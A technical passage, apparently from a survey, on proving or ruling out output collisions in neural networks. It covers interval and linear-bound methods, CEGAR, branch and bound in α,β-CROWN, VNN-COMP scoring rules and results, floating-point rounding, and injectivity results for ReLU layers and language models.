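If a slope might change sign, its mᵢ is 0 and that input stays at its centre. Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot developed this kind of argument for dynamical systems. Their tool RINO (2022) computes both kinds of approximation for systems with neural network controllers. RINO requires smooth activations, but the reasoning above also holds for ReLU networks, whose slopes are constant on each linear piece.

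For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − ½) on [0, 1] has slope 1 below ½ and slope 2 above it, and its output at the centre is ½. The inner approximation is [0, 1] and the over-approximation is [−0.5, 1.5]. A collision with outputs of 0.9 or more is therefore real, and a collision with outputs of 2 or more is ruled out. The approximations leave a collision with outputs of 1.2 or more undecided, but a forward test at x = 1 gives 1.5, which confirms that the collision is real.

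If the inner approximations of two regions' outputs overlap, the collision is real. The network |x| has slope −1 on [−1, −0.5] and slope 1 on [0.75, 2], so its inner approximations are [0.5, 1] and [0.75, 2]. Both regions therefore produce every output from 0.75 to 1. This proof doesn't require a specific pair of colliding inputs, though a search can find one by repeatedly halving the regions.

The method has the same weakness as interval analysis if it bounds the slopes with intervals. For the difference network on [−1, 1], the two neurons have slopes in [0, 2] and [0, 1], so interval subtraction gives [−1, 2] for the slope of the output. Since this interval contains both negative and positive values, m = 0 and the inner approximation shrinks to the single output f(0) = 0.

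When a network has several outputs, inner approximations computed separately for each output can't simply be combined into a box of reachable points. For example, if a layer copies an input t, which ranges from 0 to 1, to two outputs, each output can take every value from 0 to 1, but the pair (0, 1) never occurs. To prove that every point in a box is reachable, the analyst has to show that the inputs can adjust each output while keeping the others at their required values.

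An inner approximation can't rule out a collision either, because it may omit reachable outputs. SobolBox, another VNN-COMP entrant, spreads sample points evenly over the region, improves the most promising ones by optimisation, and computes the range of outputs it has found. If this range doesn't overlap the forbidden set, SobolBox reports that the requirement holds. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound.

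### How VNN-COMP checks counterexamples

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, nothing if it gives no answer, and −150 points for an incorrect result. Guessing therefore raises a tool's score on average only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. SobolBox solved 19 of 21 instances in a set based on image-generation networks, but two incorrect results brought its total for the set to −110 points.

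The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to supply a concrete input to prove it. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the organisers ignore any output values the tool reports. They run the network on the input themselves with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running trained networks, and check the result against the requirement.

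Earlier editions allowed small violations of the constraints, including the limits on the input. This enlarged the region, so one tool could prove the original requirement while another found a counterexample just outside the original region, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules separate inputs from outputs:

- The input must lie in the region exactly, with no tolerance.
- If the recomputed output is exactly in the forbidden set, the counterexample counts as correct and refutes any other tool's claim of a proof.
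- If the output misses the forbidden set by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise a proof.

For instance, if outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden, an input that gives 1.49995 earns 10 points but does not refute the property. The organisers acknowledge that the replay also involves rounding, so cases very close to the boundary may still depend on numerical details.

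Claiming a collision without a valid witness can sharply lower a tool's competition score. A late bug in a tool called Agate corrupted the inputs it submitted, and it finished with 955 results counted as incorrect and an overall score of 0. Of those, 661 were on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 sentence-classification problems. The winning tool found valid witnesses for 662 problems in that set, so most of Agate's claims there were probably true.

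### How many instances end in a witness or a proof

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances in 24 sets. The table shows the results of four of the thirteen tools. The last column includes incorrect results, of which α,β-CROWN had one and SuperSimple had 14.

| Tool | Witness | Proof | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1st) | 1,182 (35%) | 1,982 (59%) | 209 (6%) |
| Vibecheck (2nd) | 1,161 (34%) | 1,947 (58%) | 265 (8%) |
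| PyRAT (3rd) | 1,093 (32%) | 1,586 (47%) | 694 (21%) |
| SuperSimple (9th) | 1,007 (30%) | 544 (16%) | 1,822 (54%) |

SuperSimple found 85% as many witnesses as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. On these instances, a simple search finds most of the real collisions that any tool finds, and the better tools are ahead mainly because they rule out more spurious ones. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the gap in proofs.

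The safeNLP problems make simple search look more effective than it is on the other problems. The winner found 662 witnesses on safeNLP, more than half of its total, and SuperSimple found the same number. On the other problems, SuperSimple found only 66% as many witnesses as the winner. SuperSimple also proved only 161 of the safeNLP requirements, while the winner proved 418.

The shares also depend on which problems people submit. For one set of traffic-sign networks, the winner found 36 witnesses and no proofs in 45 instances. For a set of networks used in computer systems, it found 194 proofs and no witnesses. Another set includes 18 instances chosen because α,β-CROWN had failed to solve them in 1,000 seconds. The 6% without an answer therefore applies to this collection and these time limits, and could be very different for other networks.

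The winner left 209 instances unsolved, 77 of them from a set of 200 about vision transformers, a newer design for classifying images. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 and received credit for each because no tool found a counterexample. Organisers can check a counterexample with one run, but they have no comparable check for a proof, so a false claim of safety carries no penalty unless another tool finds the missed collision. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

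## Ruling a collision out by refining the analysis

If no test finds a witness, an analyst can try to rule out a flagged collision by refining the analysis to compute smaller sets that still contain every possible output. If these sets no longer overlap, that proves the collision was spurious, which a failed search for a witness does not.

### Counterexample-guided refinement

Many refinement methods follow a loop that Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000 for model checking, which searches the possible states of a system for bad ones. The loop is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR:

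1. Analyse a simplified version of the system that allows everything the real one does, and possibly more.
2. If the simplified version meets the requirement, so does the real system, and the loop ends with a proof.
3. Otherwise, extract a candidate from the failed analysis, meaning an input that breaks the requirement in the simplified version.
4. Run the candidate on the real system. If it breaks the requirement there too, it is a witness, and the loop ends.
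5. If it doesn't, make the simplified version more accurate where it went wrong on this candidate, and return to step 1.

Pulina and Tacchella's tool NeVer follows this loop by making its intervals finer. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) simplifies the network itself. To check that a single output never exceeds a threshold, it merges neurons so that the smaller network's output is at least as large as the original's for every input. If the smaller network's output never exceeds the threshold, neither does the original's.

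Merging two neurons is safe only if they affect the output in the same way. Elboher and colleagues therefore replace each hidden neuron with up to four copies that together have the same effect. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising its value either always raises the output or always lowers it. Copies in the same layer can then merge if they match in both sign and direction. If they raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of their weights for each incoming connection and the sum of their weights for each outgoing one. If they lower the output, it takes the smaller incoming weight instead. This requires non-negative incoming values, which ReLU layers always produce.

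For example, take the network g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square where both inputs run from 0 to 1. Merging its two neurons gives 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which reaches 4 at (1, 1). If outputs of 2.5 or more are forbidden, (1, 1) is a candidate, but the real output there is 2. Splitting the merged neuron restores the original network.

When a merged neuron stands for many original ones, the method uses the candidate to help choose which to split off. In an example from the paper, three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) have merged into one with weights (4, −1). On the candidate (1, 0), the originals take the values 1, 4 and 2, and the merged neuron takes the value 4. For each original, the method multiplies the difference between each of its incoming weights and the merged neuron's by the difference between their values, and keeps the largest product.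 The scores are 3 × 3 = 9, 0 and 2 × 2 = 4, so it splits off the neuron with weights (1, −2).

The loop always ends if the verifier inside it does, because enough splits restore the original network. Adding the loop to the exact solver Marabou raised the number of problems solved from 35 to 58 on a set of 90 about the aircraft system ACAS Xu, with a limit of 20 hours each. On 900 robustness problems for the same networks, it lowered the number solved from 893 to 805, but the median time on problems that both versions solved fell from 15.07 to 0.026 seconds. This is probably because a coarse network is enough for most of these proofs, while the others need many rounds of splitting. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) and *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) both build on this merging and splitting.

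### Splitting the input region

Input splitting cuts the region into smaller boxes without changing the network. Together, the interval images of these boxes contain every output from the region.

For the difference network f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), a piece [a, b] with a ≥ 0 and width w = b − a has the interval image [2a − b, 2b − a], which equals [a − w, b + w]. The exact image is [a, b], so the interval image extends w too far at each end.

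The interval images of the regions A = [0, 1] and B = [1.5, 2] overlap, although the exact images are 0.5 apart. If an analyst cuts A into pieces of width w_A and B into pieces of width w_B, the highest computed output for A is 1 + w_A and the lowest for B is 1.5 − w_B. The computed sets are therefore disjoint exactly when w_A + w_B < 0.5.

| Pieces per region | w_A + w_B | Highest output for A | Lowest output for B | Result |
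|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | overlap |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 | overlap |
| 4 | 0.375 | 1.25 | 1.375 | disjoint |

Halving only the pieces that still collide saves some work. After the first halving, the lower half of A no longer collides with any part of B. Halving just [0.5, 1] and [1.5, 1.75] again completes the proof with six pieces instead of eight.

With N equal pieces per region and a gap of δ, the condition becomes 1.5/N < δ, so N must exceed 1.5/δ. A gap of 0.01 requires at least 151 pieces per region. Wang and colleagues, who built ReluVal, give a similar bound for networks in general. If every input's interval is split into N equal parts, the excess width of the output is at most 2Lw/N, where w is the width of the region and L is the largest factor by which interval arithmetic can widen a box.

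The number of parts per input, N, therefore grows in proportion to 1/δ, but a region with n inputs needs Nⁿ boxes. Splitting each input into four parts gives 1,024 boxes for an ACAS Xu network with five inputs and about 10⁴⁷² for a small image with 784 pixels.

Selective cutting slows this growth. For the difference network, it needs only two more pieces each time the gap halves. With n input variables, however, the points whose outputs come closest to a collision can form a surface of n − 1 dimensions, and small boxes have to cover all of it.

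ReluVal also chooses which input to cut. For each input, it multiplies the largest possible slope of the output with respect to that input by the width of the input's interval, then picks the input with the largest product. In the drone example, the output is x + 2y, with the distance x between 4 and 6 and the angle y between 1 and 5. The products are 1 × 2 = 2 for the distance and 2 × 4 = 8 for the angle, so ReluVal picks the angle. If a slope never changes sign in the region, as in this example, ReluVal can check the two ends of that input's interval instead of cutting it.

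Splitting inputs never succeeds with interval arithmetic if the exact image touches the forbidden set without entering it. Suppose the difference network on [0, 1] must not produce outputs above 1. Its real output never exceeds 1, but a piece of width w ending at x = 1 has an upper bound of 1 + w, which exceeds 1 however small w is. The symbolic formula f(x) = x shows in one step that the network meets the requirement.

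### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

Because images have so many inputs, verifiers usually split image problems on neurons rather than inputs. They pick an unstable neuron and analyze the inputs that make its sum positive separately from those that make it negative. In each case the neuron is linear, so it adds no relaxation error.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) treats neuron splitting as a CEGAR loop. The candidate counterexample is the corner of the region where the verifier's existing linear bound is worst.

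For the two-input network on the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1, with outputs of 2.5 or more forbidden, the loop works as follows:

1. The linear bounds give y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, which is not enough for a proof. The bound is largest at x₁ = 1 for any x₂, and Li and colleagues' rule then takes the lower end for x₂. The candidate is (1, −1).
2. The real output at (1, −1) is 2, so the candidate is not a witness.
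3. At this point, the upper line for ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is 1 and the real value is 0. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the line and the real value are both 2. All the error comes from ReLU(x₁ + x₂), so the loop splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂.
4. Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, this neuron outputs 0 and the other outputs at most 2. This case needs no further split.
5. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the bound is x₁ + x₂ + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which is 3 at (1, 1). The real output there is 2, and the error comes from ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so the loop splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂.

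| Branch | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |

The three branches cover the whole square, and none allows an output above 2, so the collision is spurious. The same branches would prove the requirement if every output above 2 were forbidden. Neuron splitting can therefore succeed where the exact image touches the forbidden set, although with k unstable neurons it may need up to 2ᵏ branches.

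The number of branches depends on which neurons the verifier splits. A neuron with a wide range is not always the best choice. Li and colleagues show this with two neurons of equal weight whose sums range over [−2, 18] and [−4, 4]. At the candidate, the wide neuron's sum is 8 and its upper line is 9, an error of 1. The narrow neuron's sum is 0 and its upper line is 2, an error of 2. Splitting the narrow neuron therefore removes more of the error at the candidate.

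In their experiments, this rule had mixed results against BaBSR, an older rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound. On a deep network for CIFAR-10 photographs, it reduced the average number of branches from 1,699 to 8. On a wide network, it raised the average from 33,533 to 52,884 even though the median fell from 5 to 4, so a few very hard problems dominate the averages. FSB, a rule that tests several splits before choosing one, had the lowest average number of branches on all four networks, but it takes longer to choose each split.

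### Assuming that a forbidden output occurs

Refinement can also use the whole set of possible counterexamples instead of a single candidate. Yang and colleagues assume that a forbidden output occurs and add this condition to the linear constraints from the analysis. They then use linear programming to determine which input and neuron values remain possible. If none remain, the collision is spurious. Otherwise, they use the narrower ranges to tighten the relaxations and run the analysis again.

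The example has the outputs y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5), with both inputs between −1 and 1. y₂ must always be larger than y₁.

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 is always positive, so only y₁ needs a relaxation. Its sum x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−2, 2], so y₁ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1.
2. It follows that y₂ − y₁ ≥ ½x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5. The smallest value of the right side is −0.5, so the analysis flags a collision.
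3. Suppose some input does give y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0. Then ½x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≤ 0, or x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3.
4. Under this constraint, x₁ is at most 0, x₂ is at most −2/3, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −1/3 and 1.
5. With the narrower range for x₁ − x₂, the upper line becomes y₁ ≤ ¾(x₁ − x₂) + ¼.
6. Now y₂ − y₁ ≥ ¼x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25, which is at least 0.25. This contradicts the assumption in step 3, so no input breaks the requirement.

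The bound of 0.25 applies only to inputs that satisfy the constraint in step 3. All other inputs meet the requirement because the original bound is positive for them.

In Yang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, this method proved 35 of 50 robustness properties for a digit classifier with three layers of 100 neurons, compared with 14 for the linear-bound method DeepPoly alone. For nine layers of 200 neurons, it proved 36, compared with 25 for DeepPoly, but the average running time was about two and a half hours. On the 15 properties still open for the smaller network, raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 gave only two more proofs, and raising it to 50 gave no others. The method is not complete, because the ranges can stop shrinking before a contradiction appears.

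### Branch and bound in α,β-CROWN

Branch and bound splits a problem, bounds each part and discards the parts that the bounds settle. The competition winner α,β-CROWN first uses gradients to search for a witness, then computes linear bounds with optimised slopes (the α in its name), and splits the problem if these bounds are too loose. On problems with few inputs, such as controllers, it can split the input region into boxes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these boxes at once.

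When the tool splits on a neuron, it adds a constraint to each branch, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Linear-programming solvers can use this constraint, but they are slow and run poorly on graphics processors. CROWN's backward substitution is fast but ignores the constraint. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes it with a multiplier β for each split neuron.

For example, the difference network on [−1, 1] has a branch where ReLU(2x) is on and ReLU(x) is off. The output formula there is 2x, which is at most 2 on [−1, 1], so this bound can't rule out a collision with outputs of 1.5 or more. But ReLU(x) is off only if x ≤ 0. For such x and any β ≥ 0, −βx is non-negative, so 2x ≤ 2x − βx. With β = 2 the right side is 0, so the output on this branch is at most 0, which rules out the collision there.

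Without the multiplier, this branch would stay open even though no unstable neurons remain, and the method would not be complete. Every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the tool can improve β step by step, as it does the slopes α. On a common set of CIFAR-10 problems, Wang, Zhang and colleagues' method was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

Other additions reuse information from one branch in the rest of the search or discard parts of a branch early:

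- *Extra constraints.* A component called BICCOS turns logical implications found during the search into constraints that tighten the bounds for the whole problem.
- *Clipping.* *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a method that removes the parts of a branch where the requirement already holds. On networks that prove the stability of a control system, it reduced problem size and running time by more than half.
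- *Lookahead.* *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tests in advance how fixing one neuron affects others. In the difference network, for instance, if ReLU(2x) is on, so is ReLU(x). This took between 0.2% and 6% of the running time.

The lookahead experiments used image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. On all four sets of problems, the method ruled out more collisions and took less time on average. The initial gradient search had already found every real collision that the tool confirmed, so branch and bound only had to rule out the spurious ones.

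The order in which a tool examines the branches matters most when a collision is real, because the search can stop at the first witness. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) therefore prioritizes branches that seem likely to contain a counterexample. To rule out a spurious collision, the tool has to close every branch, whatever the order.

A collision between two regions involves two runs of the same network. For requirements that compare runs, *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs, instead of on the sign of each value.

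### Exact solvers

Another option is to describe the network exactly, with no relaxation, and give the whole problem to a general solver. In mixed-integer programming, each unstable neuron a = ReLU(z) with l ≤ z ≤ u gets an extra variable d that must be 0 or 1, together with these constraints:

- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
- a ≤ ud
- a ≤ z − l(1 − d)

The constraints force a = z and z ≥ 0 if d = 1, and a = 0 and z ≤ 0 if d = 0. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, they allow exactly the triangle relaxation. The solver starts from that relaxation and branches on the values of d, which amounts to neuron splitting. Tighter bounds l and u make the triangles smaller and the search shorter. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses such a solver for smaller networks, after computing l and u with its own linear bounds.

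Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine logical case analysis with arithmetic. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver that extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs to handle ReLU constraints. Elboher and colleagues used its successor, Marabou, in their experiments.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe two newer approaches in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Marabou 2.0 adds up how much a trial solution violates the ReLU constraints, then tries to reduce the total to zero. NeuralSAT records combinations of neuron signs that it has found to be impossible, so it never examines them again. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains an agent to choose the next split in an SMT-based verifier, which reduced average solving time by 5.88% to 56.20%, depending on the setting.

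### Larger networks

The ACAS Xu networks in Elboher and colleagues' experiments had 300 hidden neurons each, while the lookahead experiments used networks with millions of parameters. Most of this growth comes from running many bound calculations in parallel on graphics processors, whose memory has become a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 GB.

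The work can be divided between two graphics processors in two ways. Dividing both the weights and the calculations halved peak memory, but the tested implementation then had to use plain interval bounds for some hidden neurons. In a six-layer network, this loosened an output bound by as much as 792. Dividing only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. With this version, α,β-CROWN completed a proof for a large image classifier with 100 classes.

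During branch and bound, the slopes α took up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights helps less at that stage. The difficulty of the search depends mainly on how many neurons are unstable and how loose the bounds are, so a network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Accepting a claim that no witness exists normally means trusting the verifier's code. A proof certificate reduces the need for that trust by recording enough of the argument for a much simpler program to check it.

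For the two-input network, the certificate could list the three branches and the inequalities that prove y ≤ 2 in each:

- Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the output is at most ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding half of x₁ ≤ 1 and half of −x₂ ≤ 1 bounds this by 2.
- Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the output is x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives the bound.
- Where both sums are non-negative, the output is 2x₁. Doubling x₁ ≤ 1 gives the bound.

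The checker has to confirm that the branches cover the whole square, that each formula is correct and that the inequalities hold, but it doesn't have to search for anything. The multipliers β could play the same role in a larger proof, because any non-negative values give a valid bound, however the verifier found them.

Such a certificate grows with the number of branches, which averaged more than 50,000 for one of Li and colleagues' networks. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) instead builds a proof from a smaller network. The tool CORA merges neurons with similar bounds and replaces some fixed biases with intervals, so that the smaller network's outputs include all of the original's. A complete certificate must also prove this inclusion, because otherwise it covers only the smaller network.

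Sampling provides a weaker check when there is no certificate. Ladner and colleagues describe how ACT, one of the 2026 competition tools, runs concrete inputs through a network and compares the results with the computed bounds. A value outside its bounds shows that the verifier has an error, but agreement on every sample doesn't prove the bounds are sound.

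## Exact equality, tolerance and rounding

Most of the proofs so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the deployed network can give different outputs from that function. Whether a collision is genuine can therefore depend on what "the same output" means.

### Three meanings of "the same output"

Two outputs may be equal as real numbers when calculated exactly. They may be equal as floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store most fractions. Or they may differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

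A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, and a 64-bit one keeps 53. If a result needs more, the computer rounds it, normally to the nearest number it can store. The gaps between these numbers grow as the numbers get larger. Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart.

The two-layer network k(x) = ReLU(x + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives k(0) = 0 and k(1) = 1 in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the first layer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000 when the input is 1. The second layer then subtracts 10⁸, so both inputs give 0.

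Rounding can also make outputs differ when their exact values are equal. Suppose a neuron adds its three inputs from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic. It gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and 0.6 for (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), although the exact sums are equal because the three stored numbers are the same.

| Pair of inputs | Equal in exact arithmetic | Equal in floating point | Exact outputs within 10⁻⁶ |
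|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 in the network k (32-bit) | no | yes | no |
| (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) in the adding neuron (64-bit) | yes | no | yes |
| 0.5 and 0.5000005 in the difference network (32-bit) | no | no | yes |

The right meaning of equality depends on how the outputs are used. Floating-point equality matters if another program compares the stored numbers, and a tolerance matters if the system treats nearby outputs as a match, as photo-matching services do.

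To rule out a collision within a tolerance τ, the analyst has to show that the two computed sets are more than τ apart, since disjoint sets can still be close. The exact images of the difference network on [0, 1] and [1.5, 2] are 0.5 apart, so the spurious collision between them becomes real at any tolerance of 0.5 or more. Matching within a tolerance is also not transitive. With τ = 1, the output 0.6 matches both 0 and 1.2, but 0 and 1.2 don't match each other.

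### Proving that an exact collision exists

Random inputs almost never give exactly equal outputs, but a tolerance makes a match much easier to find. Suppose the network |x| outputs 0.75 for an input in one region, and we want to know whether some a in [−1, −0.5] gives the same output. Only a = −0.75 does, out of about 8.4 million 32-bit floating-point numbers in the interval. With a tolerance of 0.01, every a from −0.76 to −0.74 counts as a match, which is 4% of the interval.

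A change of sign can still prove that the exact collision exists. The difference |a| − 0.75 is 0.25 at a = −1 and −0.25 at a = −0.5, so it is zero somewhere in between. Small rounding errors can't invalidate this proof, because both values are far from zero.

The proof applies only to real numbers. In exact arithmetic, k(x) − 3 changes sign between x = 0 and x = 5, and k(3) = 3. In 32-bit arithmetic, the output jumps from 0 to 8 just above x = 4, so the network never outputs 3.

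For several outputs, the Poincaré–Miranda theorem gives a similar test. Let F be a continuous function on a box, with m inputs and m outputs. Suppose that for every i, the output Fᵢ is never positive on the face where input i is at its lower end, and never negative on the face where input i is at its upper end. Then F is zero somewhere in the box. The signs may be reversed for some i. If a network has more inputs than outputs, the analyst can hold the extra inputs constant.

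For example, let a network have the outputs ReLU(x₁) + ¼ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₂) − ¼ReLU(x₁) on the square where both inputs run from 0 to 1. To find out whether it can output (½, ½), subtract ½ from each output:

- F₁ lies in [−0.5, −0.25] where x₁ = 0 and in [0.5, 0.75] where x₁ = 1.
- F₂ lies in [−0.75, −0.5] where x₂ = 0 and in [0.25, 0.5] where x₂ = 1.

The signs are right on all four faces, so some input produces (½, ½). That input is (6/17, 10/17), which no binary floating-point format can store exactly. Interval arithmetic can bound F on each face, so a computer can carry out the whole test. If the signs are wrong on some face, the box may still contain a solution.

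The interval Newton test can prove either that a solution exists or that none does. For one input, let X be an interval with midpoint c, and let S be an interval that contains every slope of F on X but does not contain 0. Then compute

N(X) = c − F(c)/S.

Every zero of F in X lies in N(X), because the line from the midpoint to that zero has a slope in S. X contains no zero if it is disjoint from N(X), and exactly one if N(X) lies inside it. Otherwise, the analyst continues with the overlap of X and N(X). For several outputs, S is a matrix of intervals, and solving a system of linear equations replaces the division. At an unstable ReLU neuron, the slope interval is [0, 1].

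The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − ½) on [0, 1] has slopes in [1, 2] and outputs ½ at the midpoint.

| Output to reach | F(c) | N(X) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.4 | [0.7, 0.9] | exactly one input produces it |
| 1.6 | −1.1 | [1.05, 1.6] | no input produces it |
| 1.2 | −0.7 | [0.85, 1.2] | continue on [0.85, 1] |

On [0.85, 1], the slope is always 2, and a second step gives the single point 0.85, which does produce 1.2.

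Constraint solvers based on intervals can return small boxes that each contain an exact solution. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a workshop paper from July 2026, compared one such solver, IBEX, with the optimisation solver Gurobi on six equations in six unknown angles. IBEX returned 16 boxes. Three of the six angles in Gurobi's solution lay outside their intervals in the closest box, by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tsao and Talbot call this a soundness problem, but Gurobi is designed to accept small constraint violations. Its solution satisfies the equations within a tolerance, which is enough for many purposes but doesn't prove that they hold exactly.

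### Deciding whether a layer has any collisions

A function is injective if it never gives the same output for two different inputs. If a network is injective, every flagged collision between two disjoint regions is spurious, at least in exact arithmetic. A continuous network with fewer outputs than inputs can't be injective on a box, so most image classifiers have exact collisions somewhere.

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) studies a single ReLU layer whose d inputs can be any real numbers. It starts from a criterion that Puthawala and colleagues published in 2022. The signs of the neurons' sums divide the input space into cells in which the same neurons are on. The layer is injective exactly when, in every cell, the weights of the neurons that are on have rank d, so their outputs determine all d inputs.

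For instance, the layer with outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) is injective, because one of its neurons is on whenever x isn't zero. Inputs such as −0.8 and 0.8 merge only when the network |x| adds the two outputs. The hidden layer of the difference network, with outputs ReLU(2x) and ReLU(x), is not injective, because it maps every negative input to (0, 0).

Froese and colleagues prove that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete, even if every neuron has at most two non-zero weights. A "no" answer has a short proof, namely the set of neurons that are on in a cell of too low rank, but finding such a cell is NP-hard. The proof turns a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, into a layer:

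1. Each point has a number. One point's number is fixed at 0, and the others are the inputs.
2. Each arrow becomes a neuron that subtracts the number at one end from the number at the other and applies ReLU.
3. If the neurons that are on connect every point to the fixed one, their outputs determine all the numbers.
4. If they leave a group of points disconnected, all the numbers in that group can shift slightly without changing any output, so the layer isn't injective.

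Deciding whether some choice of numbers disconnects a group is NP-hard, but the problem is easier with few inputs. Ignoring polynomial factors, earlier methods needed up to 2ᵐ or mᵈ steps, whichever is smaller, for m neurons and d inputs. Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that needs (d + 1)ᵈ. For 5 inputs and 50 neurons, this lowers the bound from 312,500,000 to 7,776.

A network is injective if all its layers are. The reverse doesn't hold, because a later layer only has to separate the values that earlier layers can produce.

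### Collision tests on language models

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so a collision between prompts is much less likely than one between continuous inputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, studied the hidden state at the last token, a list of numbers from which the model predicts the next token. They prove that different prompts give different hidden states with probability one:

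1. For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between the hidden states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that it equals a power series around every point.
2. Such a function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with volume zero.
3. For any two different prompts, some choice of weights gives different states, so the set of weights with a collision has volume zero.
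4. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so all these sets together still have volume zero. Random starting weights avoid them with probability one.
5. A step of gradient descent can't squeeze a set of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so training preserves the result.

The proof needs smooth activations such as GELU and doesn't cover ReLU. For example, ReLU(wx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 2 for every negative w, which is half of all possible weights. The theorem also applies only to sequences of tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers contain layers that are not injective on arbitrary numerical inputs.

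Nikolaou and colleagues then searched for collisions in trained models by comparing about 5 billion pairs of prompts, drawn from 100,000 prompts in four collections of text and code. A pair counted as a collision if the distance between its states was below 10⁻⁶. They found none in any layer they tested. In the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. By their count, this gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions.

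The smallest distances are so far above the threshold that exact equality and a small tolerance give the same result for these pairs. However, the tests cover only a tiny share of all pairs, and the second test compares only prompts that differ in just their last token.

The theorem doesn't settle the question for models stored on a computer. Their weights are floating-point numbers, of which there are only finitely many, so the set of all stored models has volume zero. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to every layer but excludes low-precision training and weight or gradient clipping. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends it to a model's next-token probabilities, with the same caveat about finite precision.

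A counting argument proves that floating-point collisions exist among long prompts. The hidden state of the same Llama model has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or nearly 17 bits per token, so there are about 2⁶⁷⁹⁰⁰ prompts of 4,000 tokens, and the model accepts far longer ones. There are more prompts than states, so at least two of these prompts must have exactly the same computed state, though the argument doesn't identify which. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) uses a similar count to limit how many different sequences a finite-precision model can produce.

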